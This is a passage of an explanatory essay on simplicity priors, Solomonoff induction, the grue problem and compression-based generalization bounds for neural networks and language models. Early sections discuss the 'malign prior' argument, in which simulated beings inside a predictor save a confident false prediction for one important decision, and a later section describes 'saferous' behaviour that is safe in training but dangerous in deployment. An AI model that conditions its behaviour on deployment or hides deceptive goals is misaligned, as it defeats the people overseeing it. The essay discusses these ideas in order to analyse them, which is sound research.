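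An objection to the fourth premise is that the beings cannot control most of the simplest outputs. A program that prints the state of one cell from the first step onwards, for example, will have printed an enormous amount before life appears. Christiano replies that honest explanations have the same difficulty, because a program that simulates our universe must also skip billions of years and specify where and when to find the sensor. The beings cannot see which events their program copies to its output, but they can put the same message in many places at once.

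The fifth premise is about relative length, and Xu's numbers for it are all guesses. The beings can target only those users of M whose universal machine gives the beings' own world a short description, perhaps one in a million to one in a billion, and only the important decisions, perhaps one in 1,000. This raises the weight of their predictions in those cases by a factor of a billion to a trillion, equivalent to 30 to 40 bits. An honest program gets no such bonus unless its code specifies the same conditions. But the malign program also has to describe another world and a way to read it, and nobody knows which total is smaller.

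Even if every premise holds, the regret bound limits how much M can lose compared with an honest program, and a program that makes a confident false prediction loses its weight once the true outcome is observed. But the bound does not restrict when the errors happen, so the beings could save their false predictions for one decision. If people act on a prediction and never check it, the program that made it keeps its weight, similar to how an AIXI agent with a dogmatic prior never tests the actions it expects to go badly.

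Some critics question whether this is a problem with M. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, used to think that M reasons correctly from evidence, so if it gives serious weight to the possibility of being in a simulation, its users should too. Wyeth has since moved some way towards Christiano's view. *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate, also lists a 2022 reply by Charlie Steiner, who says in the title that the prior is malign but "not a big deal."

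### Whether a time penalty helps

A time penalty makes the first premise much less plausible. The malign program has to simulate a world until beings evolve, understand physics and study other worlds. Suppose this takes 2^300 steps. A prior based on Kt then adds a 300-bit penalty to the program's length. An honest model that covers only the sensor's surroundings and runs in 2^40 steps gets a 40-bit penalty, so the malign program has to be more than 260 bits shorter to have a higher prior probability. Xu's bonus of 30 to 40 bits is much smaller than that.

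However, the local model may be much longer before running time is counted. It has to state many facts about the Earth that a simulation of a whole universe would generate, and these could easily take thousands of bits. Because the penalty is logarithmic, even an astronomical running time adds few bits by comparison. A strict limit on the number of steps is safer, since it excludes such simulations.

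Neither remedy ensures that the remaining programs are honest. Xu reports AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's argument that a fast program can still contain a wasteful one. For example, a quick way to classify images is to search for a neural network that does it and then use that network. Requiring the search to find the fastest such network could make the whole procedure slower. The network it finds may therefore do more computation than the task needs, and the extra computation could serve some other goal.

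A review that accompanies Xu's essay adds that a powerful reasoner need not simulate another world to be influenced by it. The reasoner may only need to infer that it is probably in a simulation and guess what the simulators want. The review concludes that the danger extends to speed priors and neural networks. This argument differs from Christiano's original one and relies on the reasoner becoming very confident in long chains of speculation about other worlds. A strict time limit blocks the original route, in which a program runs a world until someone inside it takes control of the output, but it cannot rule out fast programs with goals of their own.

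### What a penalty on time costs

Any such penalty also falls on true hypotheses that are short but slow. The laws of physics may well be an example, since they are brief to state but extremely slow to apply particle by particle. Suppose the true program has 100 bits but takes 2^n steps to print n bits. Solomonoff's predictor loses at most 100 bits in total. For the speed prior based on Kt, the limit is 100 + n bits, which is a worthless guarantee because guessing every bit at random loses only n bits.

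A limit on the learner's own time also matters because even a fast rule can be slow to run in reverse. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues applied four updates of rule 30 to a row of 32 cells and hid h of the starting cells from networks that had to predict the result. The best possible loss is h bits, since the hidden cells are random. The networks reached this loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h. They apparently learned to try all 2^h possibilities and discard those that conflicted with the output so far.

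The researchers also returned to rule 54 and compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that first worked out the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct predictor did better. It extracted more structure as computing power increased, probably by learning more kinds of moving shapes and what happens when they collide. Beyond a certain point, the step-by-step network suddenly overtook it, and both the total description length and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The step-by-step network had probably found the eight-bit rule and was applying it repeatedly. Below that point, the longer hypothesis gave better predictions even though it was only approximate.

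## Whether the choice of language makes simplicity arbitrary

The length of a program depends on the universal machine that runs it. For any two machines, the invariance theorem limits the difference in length to a fixed number of bits, but that number can be arbitrarily large. Critics therefore argue that anyone free to choose the machine can defend any prediction as the simplest.

### What the invariance theorem leaves open

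Sterkenburg points out that it matters whether we choose the machines before or after the data. If we fix two machines and then consider longer and longer data, the difference between the data's complexities on the two machines, divided by the length of the data, shrinks to zero. But if we choose a machine after the data are fixed, the difference can be any size.

For any universal machine U, data D and continuation y, we can build another universal machine, V, that favours y after D. If its program begins with 0, V prints D followed by y. If the program begins with 1, V runs the rest of it on U. Every program for U is therefore only one bit longer on V, but the shortest program for D on V is the single bit 0, which predicts y. This program has a weight of 1/2, while all the others that fit D have a total weight of M(D)/2, where M is the universal distribution for U. If M(D) is 1 per cent,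 a learner that uses V predicts y with a probability of at least 99 per cent.

A translator in the other direction is long, because a program that imitates V on U has to contain D and y. For example, if a machine has a million random bits built in, a program that imitates it on an ordinary machine needs about a million bits, although a program that imitates the ordinary machine on it can be very short.

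The constant also limits the factor by which two universal priors can differ. According to *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, this factor corresponds to the probability of guessing a compiler, a program that translates one machine's language into the other's. With a 20-bit compiler, the priors can differ by a factor of about a million.

### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised the same problem for ordinary language in 1955. In his example, an emerald is "grue" if someone has already observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for the next emerald.

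Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", we have to mention observation to define "grue". But let "bleen" mean blue if observed and green if not. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if observed, and bleen if not", which also mentions observation.

*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) illustrates the problem with a sequence of bits. A learner sees ten zeros and must predict the next bit. In Python, a two-line loop prints zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then ones also needs a counter. The shorter program therefore prints another zero next. But on what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the sequence that switches to ones is simpler.

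Such a machine is easy to build. Let G run any program exactly as U does, but flip every output bit after the tenth. G is universal, because it prints any string if we give it U's program for the same string with the bits after the tenth flipped. Suppose that on U "all zeros" takes 8 bits and "ten zeros, then ones" takes 20. On G the lengths are swapped. If we ignore all other programs, then after ten zeros the learner with U gives odds of 4,096 to 1 that the next bit is a zero, and the learner with G gives the same odds that it is a one.

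If the eleventh bit is a zero, the learner with G loses about 12 bits and gives up the hypothesis it favoured. But other machines flip the output from the twelfth bit on, from the thirteenth, and so on. After any number of zeros, there is some universal machine for which a switch at the next bit is the simplest hypothesis.

### Universal priors that match any prior on finite data

The same freedom extends from single predictions to whole distributions. Leike and Hutter prove that if we blend a universal mixture with any distribution that a program can approximate from below, the result is still a universal mixture. Their dogmatic prior for AIXI relied on this. For prediction, let ρ be any computable distribution and form

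$$M' = 0.999\,\rho + 0.001\,M$$

By dominance, M′ loses at most about 10 bits more than M on any data. But M′ gives each of the roughly one million 20-bit strings almost exactly the probability that ρ gives it. Giving M a smaller share makes the match as close as we like. Ebtekar and colleagues cite Leike and Hutter for the general result that universal priors can distribute probability arbitrarily over the strings of any fixed length. They conclude that "simplicity" seems to cover any preference a person might have.

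The bound on errors doesn't help with short data either. M makes at most K(x) errors on a computable sequence x, but Leike and Hutter note that if the machine has no programs of m bits or fewer, the bound does not guarantee fewer than m errors. For example, a machine could use the first million bits of each program to decide which of the first million output bits to flip. A learner that uses this machine would treat the first million bits as coin tosses, even if they were all zeros, and would start learning only afterwards.

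### Dominance without short programs

A further objection is that Solomonoff's predictor does not need short programs. In the usual definition, fair coin flips supply the program, so an L-bit program has a weight of 2^−L. In *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015), Sterkenburg replaced the fair coin with any computable distribution that gives no single infinite sequence a positive probability. Each such distribution, combined with all the universal machines that suit it, yields exactly the same class of priors. So does a direct Bayesian mixture with all suitable choices of weights. Sterkenburg calls this a representation theorem because it describes the same priors in different ways.

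Suppose the coin lands on 1 nine times out of ten. A program of twenty 1s then has a weight of 0.9^20, or about 0.12, which is higher than the 0.1 of a program that consists of a single 0. Yet every prior that comes from a universal machine and this biased coin also comes from some other universal machine and a fair coin. We can therefore describe such a prior as a preference for short programs, but we don't have to. Rathmanner and Hutter's argument from padding, which derives the razor from indifference between strings of coin flips, also relies on the fair coin.

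Sterkenburg concludes that dominance makes the universal predictor succeed, and that it is unclear what Occam's razor adds. This seems right about success in the long run, because the proof of the regret bound requires only that each hypothesis have a positive weight. But the bound is minus the logarithm of that weight, so how soon the predictor succeeds depends on the weights. A learner that gives the true hypothesis a weight of 2^−20 loses at most 20 bits more than that hypothesis would, while for a learner that gives it a weight of 2^−1,000,000 the limit is a million bits. Dominance gives no reason to prefer either learner, and neither does Occam's razor unless a language has been fixed.

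### Occam algorithms and their opposites

The philosopher Daniel Herrmann made a similar objection in 2020 to a different defence of the razor, which relies on theorems from the 1980s about Occam algorithms. An Occam algorithm is a learner that finds a rule which fits its examples and has a sufficiently short description. The theorems show that such a learner will probably make few errors on new examples. Herrmann observed that the proof uses only the fact that there are few short rules. A learner that considered an equally small set of very complex rules would have the same guarantee, if one of those rules fitted the data. Herrmann called such a learner an "anti-Occam" algorithm, and added that which rules are short depends on the encoding.

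Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that there may be no "most complex" rules, because a rule can have infinitely many descriptions of increasing length. Their more important point is that the learner's set of rules must contain one that fits, and the learner does not know the true rule in advance. The learner can start with the shortest descriptions and raise the length limit until the set includes the true rule, but has no such procedure for an arbitrary set of complex rules.

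They still agree with Herrmann that none of this makes simple rules more likely to be true. Any other discrete quantity with a lowest value could replace length, and they defend length only as a practical way to organise a search. They quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that "[n]o logical argument can possibly connect simplicity with credibility". The search also works in a gruesome language, although it may have to go through far more rules before it reaches the true one.

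### Waiting for more data

The most common reply to the language problem is that it disappears with enough data. *Foundations of Probability Theory for AI* (2013) grants that the universal prior depends on the machine, but describes the probabilities as relatively insensitive to it when there is a lot of data. Neth derives a precise version from a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Any two Solomonoff priors dominate each other, so neither gives zero probability to something the other considers possible. It follows that each learner is certain, with probability one, that their predictions will converge. (There are still some sequences on which they never do.)

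This reply does not help in the short run, and gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green. Neth sets that problem aside and argues that the reply also conflicts with another defence of Solomonoff induction. Nobody can compute Solomonoff induction, and its defenders usually answer that we can use a computable approximation. By Putnam's argument, every computable prior assigns zero probability to some computable sequence, and two approximations may assign zero probability to different sequences. In that case they do not dominate each other, so the convergence theorem does not apply.

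In Neth's simplest example, one prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss and the other gives probability 1 to all bits being zeros. The first gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 however many zeros have come before. Neth also cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which implies that agents with priors of this kind can assign a positive probability to shared evidence driving them towards the greatest possible disagreement. Defenders could accept only approximations that are certain to converge, but these would all have to rule out some of the same computable sequences in advance, which is the kind of assumption the universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

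The dilemma is real, but it is less serious than it seems for someone choosing between two particular approximations, because an equal mixture of the two is computable and its loss is at most one bit greater than that of the better one. Mixing does not help with the infinitely many approximations left out of the mixture, including the grue-like ones.

### The search for a natural machine

If waiting does not solve the problem, we might rule out the strange machines. One proposal is to allow a machine only if short translators connect it to a reference machine in both directions. This excludes the machine with a million random bits built in, because one of its translators is very long. However, Leike and Hutter point out that we then have to choose the reference machine, and if we choose a strange one, the test will allow other strange machines like it.

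In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Markus Müller tried to define the probability of a string without relying on any one reference machine. In his approach, universal machines simulate one another at random, and a machine is more likely to simulate another if the program it needs to do so is short. Machines that are hard to simulate should then come up rarely. If the process settled into stable long-run frequencies, these would give every machine a weight without anyone having to choose it. Leike and Hutter call the attempt remarkable but unsuccessful, because no such stable distribution exists.

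Averaging over all machines does not remove the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) models how machine learning systems train on a data set, using a learner that starts with a prior over universal machines and updates it as it sees more sequences. Young proves that the priors one can build this way are exactly the ordinary Solomonoff priors, so choosing weights for the machines is equivalent to choosing one machine. The learner's error is finite whatever that machine is, but a poor choice can make the bound on the error arbitrarily large.

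Rathmanner and Hutter point out that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, because two universal machines give every string the same complexity if they encode the machines they simulate in the same way. They suggest looking for a natural encoding, which they think is easier to argue for than a natural machine, although they admit that this "by no means solves the problem". Their approach may help people agree in practice. But an encoding probably seems natural to us because we are used to similar ones, and Goodman's speakers of "grue" could find theirs natural for the same reason.

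### Why past problems cannot supply the first bias

Habit might still be a good guide if it reflects past success. Goodman's own solution was to prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in many more successful predictions.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that past success cannot justify a bias unless some bias was already there. Suppose there are N learning problems, each with its own function from n inputs to k values, and the learner has fully solved m of them. No previous problem restricts the next function, so the number of ways to complete the list is

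$$k^{(N-m)n}$$

and each of the k^n possible functions comes next in exactly k^((N−m−1)n) of these. The proof gives every function a number. The list of problems is then itself a function, from the position of a problem to the number of its solution, so the counting argument for a single problem applies again. If someone has solved a thousand problems with the 19 numbers, and the solution was a straight line every time, all 19^19 tables are still equally common as the next solution among the possible lists.

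They make the same argument with evolution. Imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with one of the 19^19 tables. Each day brings a new input, and a creature survives only if its table returns that same number. Selection then changes the population exactly as Bayes' rule changes a prior. If all tables were equally common at the start, creatures that survive three days are no more likely than the others to survive the fourth. If even 1 per cent of the creatures started with the function f(x) = x, nearly all those that survive three days will also survive the fourth.

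Ebtekar and colleagues expect a real population to start with a bias of this kind, because molecules can form simple computing machines, and simple circuits then arise more often than complicated ones. This may explain where our bias came from, but it doesn't show that the bias will keep working, because to assume that simple circuits will still suit the world is to extrapolate from the past again.

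### Accessibility from a vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues therefore give up on absolute simplicity. Following the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, they favour predictors that are accessible to the learner, whether or not they are simple in any other sense. Information is accessible to a learner if a short string is enough for the learner to find it. Someone without a copy of *Hamlet* needs the full text, perhaps compressed. A one-line command can fetch the play on a computer with internet access, and the title is enough for someone who knows it by heart. No short string is enough for anyone to find next year's sports results. The information that a learner already has is its "information vantage point".

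To formalise this, they give the universal machine U an extra tape q, which holds everything the learner can already look up. M^q(x) is the probability that U's output begins with x when U can read q and runs a program whose bits are chosen by coin flips. A program can be short because it copies most of what it needs from q. If the learner knows several programming languages, q contains an interpreter for each, and a program only has to specify which one to use. Switching between known languages then adds only a few bits to the program, instead of a whole translator.

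Now take a rival predictor μ_p with code p. The extra information that p holds about the data x is the number of bits the learner would save by reading p as well as q:

$$I^q(p:x) = \log_2 \frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

Their theorem states that, for any data x, the learner's regret against the rival is at most this amount plus a constant c that depends only on U:

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le I^q(p:x) + c$$

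Here L is the total log loss. The proof has three steps:

1. The regret is log₂ of μ_p(x)/M^q(x), by the definition of log loss.
2. A learner that can read p can run it. M^p is a mixture that includes this option, so by dominance μ_p(x) is at most a constant times M^p(x).
3. A learner that can also read q can ignore it, so M^p(x) is at most a constant times M^{p,q}(x). Substituting this into the regret gives the extra information plus a constant.

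The older bound used the length of the rival's code, so it was useless against a rival with a billion bits of code. The new bound is small if most of those bits are random numbers unrelated to the data. A rival can do 1,000 bits better by storing 1,000 random test labels in its code.

A second theorem limits the chance of building such a rival. Suppose a program of r bits, which can read q and flip coins, writes the rival's code. The chance that the code holds more than r + k bits of extra information about x is at most about 2^−k, again up to a constant in the number of bits. With k = 20, this bound is about one in a million. The same limit applies to engineers if they are physical systems that a computer could simulate.

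In the example of the 19 numbers, a person can easily write a program that chooses f₁(x) = x after the first observation, f(4) = 4. To write one that chooses the cubic f₂ at that point, they would have to build in something equivalent to the two later observations.

### What the theorem justifies

Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that M^q may predict badly, but claim that no realistic alternative would do much better. This is a reason to use M^q if one could, and a stronger one than the statement that simple theories tend to be true, for which they offer no argument. But it does not show that the world suits M^q's bias towards simplicity. If the data have no pattern that anyone can find, M^q and all the realistic alternatives will predict badly. The proof also supports Sterkenburg's view, because it uses dominance at every step and never assumes that short programs are more likely to be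 right.

The choice of language still matters somewhat, because the constant c depends on U. Ebtekar and colleagues recommend a U that people can agree on and that keeps the constants small. This is probably good enough for a long stretch of data, but not for predicting the next emerald, because a wrong prediction about one emerald may add only a few bits of loss, and the constant could be larger than that.

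It also matters where the learner stores its past observations. If a thousand green emeralds are part of the sequence it has been predicting, its total regret against "always green" is bounded, so the probability it assigns to blue must approach zero as the sequence grows. If they are recorded on the tape q instead and the learner starts afresh with the next emerald, the probability of blue never falls below some fixed positive number, however many green emeralds the tape records. This is because a fresh learner must predict the new data nearly as well as any short program does, and "the first one is blue" is a very short program.

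Ebtekar and colleagues describe a version of grue for AI systems, in which a response is "saferous" if it is safe while some condition holds and dangerous otherwise. If the condition holds throughout a system's training but not once it is in use, the safe responses it is trained on are also saferous. They suggest most techniques for getting a language model to ignore its safety training introduce a condition of this sort. The theorem does not guarantee that the system has learned "safe", because both rules may be accessible and the training data do not distinguish them.

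The guarantee is also specific to log loss, which lets a learner hedge. If the learner must name the next bit and we count its mistakes, Putnam's construction produces a sequence on which M^q is wrong every time. On the same sequence, either "always 0" or "always 1" is right at least half the time, and neither uses extra information about the data.

The largest gap is that the theorem sets no limit on computing time. M^q is incomputable, and anything that a short program could eventually work out counts as already accessible. Ebtekar and colleagues remark that with unlimited computing power for the search, even Plato might have found the transformer design of current language models. They leave accessibility under a time limit to future work.

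They do describe an approximation that, like Levin search, gives shorter programs a larger share of the computing time. It competes well with predictors that are both short and fast, but its running time grows exponentially with the length of the predictor it has to find. The choice of language therefore matters much more for this approximation than it does in the theorem. A translator that adds 30 bits to a program adds at most 30 bits to the learner's total loss, but the search may take a billion times as long to reach that program.

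## What a short description guarantees about errors on new data

A regret bound compares a predictor with other predictors, so it can hold even if they all predict badly. But someone who has trained an image classifier usually wants to know how large its error on new examples can be, given its error on the training examples. Statistical learning theory provides bounds on this error, assuming that the training and new examples are independent draws from the same source.

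### Small classes

If a classification rule is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its share of errors on n random examples behaves like the share of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. For large n, that share is close to the rule's true error, the share it would get wrong in the long run. This reasoning fails for a trained rule, because the learner picked it for its low training error, and among enough rules some will do well by luck.

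The classical solution is uniform convergence, which requires the training error to be close to the true error for every rule in the class at once. For a class of N rules, adding up the N chances of a misleading sample shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

$$|\text{true error} - \text{training error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln N + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 training examples, there is at least a 95% probability (δ = 0.05) that a rule's error on those examples and its error on new data differ by at most 1.0 percentage points for a class of a thousand rules, and by at most 1.3 percentage points for a class of a million.

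Infinite classes need a different measure of size. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3 because they can label three points in all eight ways, provided the points do not lie in a row, but cannot label any set of four points in all sixteen ways. The family sin(αx) has only one parameter but infinite VC dimension, because it can fit any labels on any number of suitably placed points. For problems with two labels, uniform convergence holds exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and a lower dimension gives a tighter guarantee.

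The guarantee depends only on the size of the class, so complicated rules can have it too, as Herrmann observed of Occam algorithms. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this by taking any class and any fixed rule f, and reversing each member's answer wherever f answers 1. If f is complicated, the members may become very complicated too, but the class can still label exactly as many points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is the same. A similar result holds for Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class can match random signs. The guarantee that textbook bounds give for linear models with small weights also holds for weights close to any other point fixed in advance.

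### Random labels and double descent

The VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so the classical guarantee is useless for large networks. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published evidence that training isn't limited to a small part of the class, for which the guarantee might have been useful. They replaced the labels of a standard image collection with random ones and trained ordinary networks on them. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly, although there was nothing to learn that could help with new images. With the real labels, the same networks had low error on both training and new images. If training could reach only a small class, the networks would have had a high training error on random labels, close to their true error.

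The researchers also switched off three common safeguards against overfitting: weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training; dropout, which disables random parts of the network; and data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. The networks still did well on new images, though slightly worse than with the safeguards on.

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues described a related pattern, double descent. As they enlarged the class of models, the error on new data first fell and then rose, as classical statistics predicts, until the class was just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. When they enlarged the class further, the error fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

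Neither result contradicts a theorem of learning theory, though researchers first treated both as a challenge to it. A guarantee that covers every possible source of data requires a small class, but a large class may still do well on a particular source. Both effects also occur outside deep learning. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that others had observed double descent decades earlier, and that Wilson and Izmailov reproduced the random-label results in 2020 with Gaussian processes, an older statistical method. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several methods other than neural networks, the second descent disappears if one measures capacity by an effective number of parameters.

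The network trained on real labels and the one trained on random labels come from the same class, so the size of the class cannot explain why only the first generalises, but their description lengths might.

### A bound for a single rule

Choose a prefix-free code for classification rules before seeing the data, and let L(h) be the length of the code word for rule h, in bits. A rule whose true error is above ε gets n independent examples all right with a probability of less than

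$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le e^{-\varepsilon n}$$

Now give each rule its own limit on the probability of being misled, δ · 2^−L(h). By Kraft's inequality, these limits add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−εn) equal to the limit for h and solving for ε gives the Occam bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all n examples satisfies

$$\text{true error} \le \frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

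For a rule of 1,000 bits, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 693 + 3, so the true error is at most 1.4 per cent. But a million 32-bit weights take 32 million bits to write out in full, which raises the bound to about 444. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. The bound falls below 1 only if the whole network can be described in less than about 72,000 bits, or 0.07 bits per weight.

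The bound distinguishes real labels from random ones. With ten categories, 50,000 random labels contain about 166,000 bits of information. By the counting argument for incompressible strings, almost certainly no rule with a much shorter code word fits them all. For a network that fits them, the bound on the error rate is therefore about 2.3 or more, so it correctly guarantees nothing. A network with the same architecture that fits the real labels may have a far shorter description.

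If the rule gets some training examples wrong, a similar argument gives

$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{L(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With the same numbers, the margin is 8.3 percentage points instead of 1.4.

Neither version accounts well for networks that fit noisy labels perfectly and still predict new data well. Suppose there are two labels and the source flips each one with a probability of 10 per cent, so no rule can have a true error below 10 per cent. If a network fits every training label, its description must record which labels were flipped, which takes about 0.47 bits per example. Its Occam bound therefore stays above about 32 per cent, however much data there is. A short rule that ignores the flips has a better guarantee, because its training error is about 10 per cent and the margin added to it shrinks as n grows.

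### PAC-Bayes bounds

The Occam bound grows with the number of bits needed to specify the exact value of every weight, even if many nearby values would work equally well. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid this by covering distributions over weights. The learner fixes a prior distribution π over the weights before seeing the data. After training, it chooses another distribution ρ and classifies each example with weights drawn from ρ. This second distribution is called the posterior, although it need not come from Bayes' rule.

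The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), the average of ln(ρ/π) under ρ, takes the place of the code length. One version, due to Olivier Catoni, holds with probability at least 1 − δ for all ρ at once:

$$\mathbb{E}_\rho[\text{true error}] \le \mathbb{E}_\rho[\text{training error}] + \frac{\lambda}{8n} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}$$

The learner must choose the positive number λ in advance. At the best value, the last two terms add up to √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)). If ρ puts all its weight on one network h, the divergence is ln(1/π(h)), which equals L(h) ln 2 in the matching code. The bound then reduces to the earlier one for a single rule.

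A wider posterior needs fewer bits. Suppose the prior spreads a weight evenly between −1 and 1, and the network works equally well with that weight anywhere in an interval of width 1/4. A posterior spread evenly over this interval needs 3 bits, while stating the weight as a 32-bit number takes 32. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to obtain non-vacuous bounds, meaning bounds better than random guessing, for networks with many more weights than training examples. Related bounds use the size of the weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) derives such bounds from description length.

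### From image classifiers to language models

A network that compresses well can also get a useful bound without random weights. In 2019 Wenda Zhou and colleagues used compression to obtain non-vacuous bounds at the scale of ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. In 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues built the compression into training by restricting the weights to

$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pw$$

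Here θ₀ is a random starting point and P is a random matrix. Both are fixed in advance, so only the much shorter vector w has to be described. They rounded the entries of w to a few allowed values and compressed the result.

Language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word), pose two further problems. The bounds require independent examples and a loss with an upper limit, but the tokens in a document are not independent and log loss has no upper limit. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) treated whole documents as the independent examples. To limit the loss, they mixed each prediction with a small share of random guessing, which keeps every token's probability from falling too close to zero. They trained GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, on a collection of web pages with over 9 billion tokens. Their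 method, SubLoRA, represents the change to each large weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices and restricts these to a random subspace as before.

| Measure | Random guessing | Bound with SubLoRA | Bound for ordinary GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token is not the model's first choice | 99.99% | 96.41% | 100% |
| Next token is not in its top 10 | 99.98% | 77.90% | 100% |
| Next token is not in its top 100 | 99.80% | 58.34% | 100% |
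| Log loss, bits per token | 15.62 | 12.12 | 70.76 |

These were the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, but they apply to a model that predicts text poorly. On held-out text, the SubLoRA model had a loss of 10.53 bits per token, compared with 4.35 for ordinary GPT-2, and it often wrote ungrammatical sentences. For versions with up to 849 million weights, the bounds on log loss were slightly better, between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each training sequence, the bounds got worse, and the bound on how often the model's top prediction is wrong became vacuous.

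Counting documents as data points is wasteful, since a training set contains far more tokens than documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counts every token instead, using theorems for sequences of dependent events. This gave non-vacuous bounds with much milder compression, including storing each weight with fewer bits (quantisation). The bounds covered models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights and generates good text.

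A bound that counts tokens rather than documents keeps the contexts in the training data fixed and limits the average loss if the next token after each context were drawn again. This is weaker than a guarantee for new documents, and nobody has fully worked out how the two are related.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound by taking into account how much the loss varies from token to token. Let C be the model's code length divided by the number of training tokens, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). For a vocabulary of V tokens, the bound is approximately

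$$\text{new loss} \le \text{training loss} + C\ln V + \Sigma\sqrt{C} + \sqrt{2C} + \text{loss from quantisation}$$

where Σ measures the variation. In a typical case, a model has 20 training tokens per weight, a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per weight, so C is about 1/9. The four added terms are then roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1 nats, for a total of 1.8. With a training loss of about 2 nats, the guarantee is 3.8 nats per token, compared with about 11 for random guessing. A loss of 3.8 nats is like choosing evenly among 45 tokens, and a loss of 2 nats is like choosing among 7. The bound is informative, but still very loose.

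The bound was tested on Pythia checkpoints with about 20 training tokens per weight, stored at 4 bits per weight. It became tighter as the models grew, because larger models had less variable losses and quantisation increased their loss less. Its largest term, C ln V, stayed the same because code length and the number of training tokens both grew in proportion to the number of weights.

### Describing the training run instead of the weights

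A billion-weight model trained on a single sentence contains very little information, but storing its weights at 4 bits each still takes 4 billion bits. We could instead describe the training data and let the receiver repeat the training, but this also wastes bits because the description includes every unpredictable detail of the text, whether or not the model learned anything from it.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems with a pair of networks. A teacher trains on real data, while a student trains only on text that it generates itself. At each step, the student proposes many batches of text, and the encoder selects one so that the accepted batch has the same distribution as the teacher's output. The proposals come from a random seed that the receiver also has, so the encoder only needs to send the number of the accepted batch. If the student already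 matches the teacher, the encoder can accept the first proposal and the message is very short. If they differ by 10 bits, finding a suitable batch takes about 2^10 proposals, and sending its number takes about 10 bits. The total code length is roughly the sum of these differences over the training run, and it does not depend directly on the number of weights or the randomness of the data.

For models trained with 20 tokens per weight, this comes to about 1 bit per weight. The term C ln V is then about 0.4 nats, compared with 1.5 at 4 bits per weight. The bounds are the tightest so far for models with up to a billion weights. They are tighter than 4-bit quantisation would give even if it lost no accuracy, and they tighten as models grow because the code length per weight falls. At a fixed loss, larger models also had shorter codes in total.

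The method also predicts overfitting. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the training loss kept falling, but after about one pass, the code length rose fast enough to worsen the bound.

The guarantee applies to the student, not to the teacher or a model trained in the ordinary way. Sending a student by this method would be impractical, since the number of proposals grows exponentially with the difference between the two networks. But the bound only requires that the code exist. The researchers can calculate the code's approximate length by drawing batches directly from the teacher, which takes 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training.

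### Any code will do if it comes first

The derivation of the Occam bound does not require short code words to belong to simple rules. Suppose someone draws a network's million weights at random and reserves the one-bit code word 0 for that network. If it then classifies all 50,000 examples correctly, its true error is at most 0.008 per cent, with the same 95 per cent confidence. This is reasonable, because a network chosen without regard to the data would practically never pass such a test unless its true error was very low. The bound gives no guarantee if the code word is reserved after training.

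The bound is therefore tighter when the guess about the data is good, whether or not the guess is simple. Ebtekar and colleagues make the same point about PAC-Bayes. If one relabels the hypotheses and changes the prior and posterior to match, neither the divergence between the prior and posterior nor the margin between training error and true error changes.

In practice, researchers often choose a code based on program length. Lotfi and colleagues use a Solomonoff-style prior that treats the network's architecture as given. They use the size of a compressed version of the trained network, plus a few bits to mark its end, as an upper limit on the network's Kolmogorov complexity. If switching to another programming language requires a 1,000-bit translator, the translator adds 1.4 percentage points to the Occam bound with 50,000 examples, but almost nothing with billions.

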